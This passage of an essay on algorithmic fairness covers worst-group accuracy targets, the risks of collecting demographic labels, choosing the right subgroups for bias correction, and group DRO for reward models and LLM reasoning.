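Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, suggest testing whether a model is good enough for each group instead of whether it is equally good for all. In their stricter version, the developer must show with statistical confidence that accuracy in every group is above a minimum. If observed accuracy is 80% among 25 people, the developer can claim only that accuracy is above about 67%, while the same result among 1,000 people supports a claim of above 78%. The developer therefore has a reason to collect more data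 on small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues also criticise an earlier approach that multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, that approach gives no protection to a group that makes up less than 1%.

### The need for group labels

Both new objectives require the developer to know which group each person belongs to. These group labels matter even more for choosing between trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points, about as much as it did with ordinary training.

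In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve describe the risks of collecting demographic labels. A record of someone's race or sexuality can expose them to the discrimination it was meant to prevent, and an organisation may later use it for purposes the person never agreed to. Asking people directly gives them the most control, but many will not answer. Guessing from names or photographs fills the gaps, but it produces more mistakes and often happens without people's knowledge. Collecting the data can also put whole communities at risk by expanding surveillance and letting an organisation decide what membership of a group means. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend using methods that protect privacy and giving the affected communities a role in governing the data, rather than avoiding collection altogether.

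For American lenders, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would probably rule out weighting applicants by race in any case.

The available group labels may also be the wrong ones to correct by. A chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex prompted the study *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Rebalancing the data by sex did not help, because the model was relying on chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which were not equally common in men and women. The researchers built similar problems into four datasets and trained 306 models with different groupings. Accuracy in the worse-served group was 70.5% without any correction. Averaged across group DRO and resampling, it was 69.4% when they corrected by that group's own label and 77.9% when they corrected by the misleading feature combined with the outcome. A developer therefore has to find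 out what causes a gap between two groups before deciding to reweight by them.

Some methods show promise when group labels are noisy or missing. Correcting by the right groups still helped in these experiments when half of the labels were noisy. Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete method guarded against high losses without any labels. On Kim and colleagues' five tasks, however, a method that does not construct groups reached only 47.8%. Estimated groups worked much better there, but they can miss the people the correction is meant to help. When Kim and colleagues trained on incomes in Massachusetts and tested on Michigan, their method lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 66.4%. Using the true groups restored the lost accuracy, which suggests that the estimated groups did not match them.

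A developer can sometimes define groups from information already in the records. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies group DRO to patients grouped by which medical tests they have had. A lender could treat people with little credit history as a group. When sensitive labels are unavoidable, *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) adapts the training to limit what the trained model can reveal about individuals, but the developer still has to collect a label for every training record.

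### Pooled preferences in language models

Developers face the same choice of objective when they train language models on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. In the usual version, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted share of people who prefer the first answer.

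Suppose that 95% of raters belong to a majority, 80% of whom prefer answer A to answer B. The other 5% belong to a minority, 90% of whom prefer B. Overall, 76.5% of the ratings favour A. A reward model fitted to the pooled ratings reproduces that figure, and a language model trained with that reward model learns to give everyone A.

Group DRO would treat the two sets of raters as groups and minimise the larger of their losses. With the logistic loss that reward models normally use, the larger loss is smallest when the predicted share is one half, so the reward model would score A and B equally. The minority's preference would no longer disappear, but the majority would lose most of its influence on this question. If users' requests or stated preferences showed which answer they wanted, a reward model that used this information could score A higher for some users and B higher for others.

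Researchers have begun to use group DRO to train language models, sometimes with groups of problems rather than people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts reasoning problems by difficulty and trains for the group with the highest loss, because common or easy problems can otherwise dominate the average. A developer can measure a problem's difficulty without collecting personal information, but protecting a minority of raters in the same way would require knowing or guessing who belongs to it.
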